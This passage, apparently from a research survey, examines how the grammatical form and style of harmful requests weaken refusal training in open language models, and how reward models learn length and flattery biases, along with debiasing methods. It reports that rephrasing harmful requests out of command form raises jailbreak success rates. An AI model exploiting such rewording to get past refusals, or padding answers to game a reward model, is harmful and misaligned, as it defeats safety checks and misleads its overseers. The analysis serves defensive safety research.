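Klerings and colleagues ran the same test with 100 harmful requests on 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful if a model gave a harmful answer in at least one of ten tries. The most effective grammatical form raised the success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points over plain commands, depending on the model. Larger models weren't reliably safer, and in three of the eight model families the larger model had the bigger increase.

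The models' internal activity still carried information about harm. A simple classifier trained on that activity, using only commands, distinguished harmful from harmless requests with about 70% accuracy for every form of request. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harm but fail to act on it. However, 70% accuracy is modest, so weaker recognition could explain some of the failures.

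They then used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Gemma-2 2B that responds to commands. When they amplified it, the model refused all the harmful non-command requests it had previously answered. Amplifying random features caused refusals of only 18% of these requests. For harmless requests that sound harmful, amplifying the command feature turned 49% to 66% of the answers into refusals. In a separate test, they found no sign that command form alone triggers refusal of everyday requests. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on harm and wording together.

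Other evidence shows that content matters. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) swapped internal activity between 42 pairs of matched requests in the open model OLMo-3-7B and found that refusal depended on harm rather than on broader moral judgements. In a less direct check on Llama, however, refusal drew on broader moral content.

The dependence on wording probably comes from the training data. In three open post-training datasets, 59% to 87% of the requests ended with a command, depending on the stage of training. To test whether this matters, Klerings and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B three times, changing only the safety examples. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

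| Safety examples in training | Harmful requests as commands | Harmful requests in the most vulnerable other form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% |
| Commands only | 0% | 85% |
| Mixed grammatical forms | 23% | 8% |

The second column of results uses the form that was worst after training on commands only. The paper calls the drop from 85% to 8% a reduction in the worst case, but after mixed training the worst case is commands, at 23%. The overall improvement is still large, and scores on four tests of general ability barely changed. The experiment changed the style of the safety examples and held their content fixed, so it provides better evidence than most of the image studies that a spurious correlation causes the weakness.

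In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied words that specify a particular kind of answer, such as a list. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and cut each one down to its core phrase. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the full request than with the core phrase. But cutting a request can also change its content. "Create a list of healthy snacks" is a definite request, while "healthy snacks" only names a topic, and a model might respond to a bare topic with a harmless definition.

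Their training experiments avoid this problem. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions rewritten in different styles. The model became much more likely to comply with harmful requests in the style it had been trained on, probably because it had learned to associate that style with harmless requests.

Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples in the same style as the new training data. In the style where training most weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of harmful requests rose by 56.7 points without safety examples and by 9.6 points with ordinary ones, but fell by 8.6 points with style-matched ones. Like the mixed grammatical forms, the matched examples break the link between style and label.

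Nearly all of these tests used open models, many of them from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for the latest commercial systems.

### Reward models that ignore length and format

Much post-training relies on a *reward model*, which scores answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person, or another model, has marked the better one. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of two answers, the usual model of these choices is

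$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores. If the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the language model learns to pad its answers. Here the quality of an answer is content, and its length, formatting and flattery are style. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), state-of-the-art reward models still have such biases.

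In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the penalties of Veitch and colleagues to this problem. They sort answers into groups by length and penalise differences between the groups' reward distributions. One version compares all answers, and the other compares preferred and rejected answers separately. Both versions can remove differences in reward that reflect quality. If complete answers are better and also longer, a reward model that scores all lengths alike can't fully reward completeness. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this limit for cases where content and style share a common cause.

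Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, tried to recover the content first and then train a reward model on it alone. Their method, CARD, is supported by an identifiability theorem for cases where developers can measure the style they want to ignore, such as length. If the distribution of the style variables changes enough with that measurement, the data determine all the hidden variables that are independent of the measurement, up to an invertible transformation. The theorem also assumes that the hidden variables vary continuously and that each combination of their values produces a different text. Real text can't meet both conditions, because there aren't enough different texts for all the combinations.

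A second theorem covers styles that nobody has measured. It uses several raters and treats whatever influences all of them as content. Length therefore counts as content if it sways every rater, as Ng and colleagues acknowledge.

They tested CARD with two artificial biases. In the flattery test, a phrase agreeing with the user usually accompanied the correct answer during training. In the topic test, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. They then weakened or reversed these links. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across the test conditions.

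| Reward model | Flattery | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD is clearly the most stable, but 60% is still low for a choice between two answers. In its ablation, a reward model that used both the content and the style variables reached 55% on the topic test. So 24 of the 29 points gained over the ordinary model came from the new representation as a whole, and only 5 from leaving out style. Leaving out style mattered more on a separate measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

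*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, which splits a model's representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from the "causal" part only. This doesn't require measuring style. A second network is trained to predict preferences from the other part, and training removes whatever information in that part improves the prediction. CausalAdv does the reverse and trains its style representation to predict the label.

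However, the objective doesn't separate spurious predictors of preference from causal ones. If length predicts preferences in the data, training pushes length out of the non-causal part and into the causal part. The paper reports that CausalRM is less sensitive to length and flattery, but the objective alone doesn't explain why.

Removing one bias can also create another problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* finds that correcting one bias redirects the language model towards the biases that remain. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds signs of overcorrection in reward models trained to have no length bias.

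### Pairs that differ only in content or only in style

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, teach a reward model the distinction through examples. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of artificial pairs to the training data:

1. **Pairs that differ in content.** A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred".
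2. **Pairs that differ only in style.** The method attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is relevant any longer, so any remaining preference must come from something else, such as length or tone.

For a tie, the loss is $-\tfrac12[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)]$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. This loss is smallest when the scores are equal. Developers don't have to name any style in advance.

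The next table compares Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better answer, and reWordBench repeats the test after changes that should preserve the meaning. All three models are based on Gemma-2-9B, and an open model generated Crome's artificial answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench, safety questions | reWordBench |
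|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 76.1% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 73.8% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 83.5% | 67.9% |

Crome has the highest accuracy on both benchmarks, but its accuracy still falls 17 points when the inputs change, compared with 18 for RRM and 21 for the ordinary model. Most of its advantage over RRM therefore comes from judging the original answers more accurately rather than from ignoring style.

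In the ablation, Crome trained on content pairs alone did worse than every version that also used tie pairs. Ties with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer so that its content matched the better one. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, but warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content.

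### Where the analogy with images breaks down

Text has no counterpart to the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. Replacing one word can turn a question about killing a process into one about killing a person, while rewriting a whole sentence may leave the request unchanged, so counting changed words can't separate changes of style from changes of content. As with unrestricted attacks on images, every test of rewording needs a person or another model to judge whether the meaning stayed the same.

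That judgement can be difficult, because a change of tense may turn a request for instructions into a question about history, and a change of format may turn instructions into a story without usable detail. A model that answers the new version hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Klerings and colleagues partly allow for this by counting an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful. Their automatic judge agreed with human labels on 91.7% of 120 responses.

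Safety labels also differ from the label for an animal in a photograph because developers decide what a model should refuse. *CourtGuard* examines whether benchmark labels change under different safety policies. It predicts few changes for XSTest, whose safe prompts are mostly clear cases, but says that questions about private information can be ambiguous. If one policy permits fiction about a crime and another forbids it, format is content under the first policy and style under the second. A model trained to ignore format would then follow only the second policy correctly.

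When labels follow a written policy, content can be defined as whatever the policy mentions, so the definition doesn't depend on what people happen to notice, as it does for image labels. Preference labels follow no such rule. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate that length is a dominant style factor in how people vote between answers. If so, length is one of the causes of the label, and a reward model that ignores it predicts those votes less well. Calling length spurious is then a decision about which human preferences a model should follow, which we can't make from preference data alone.
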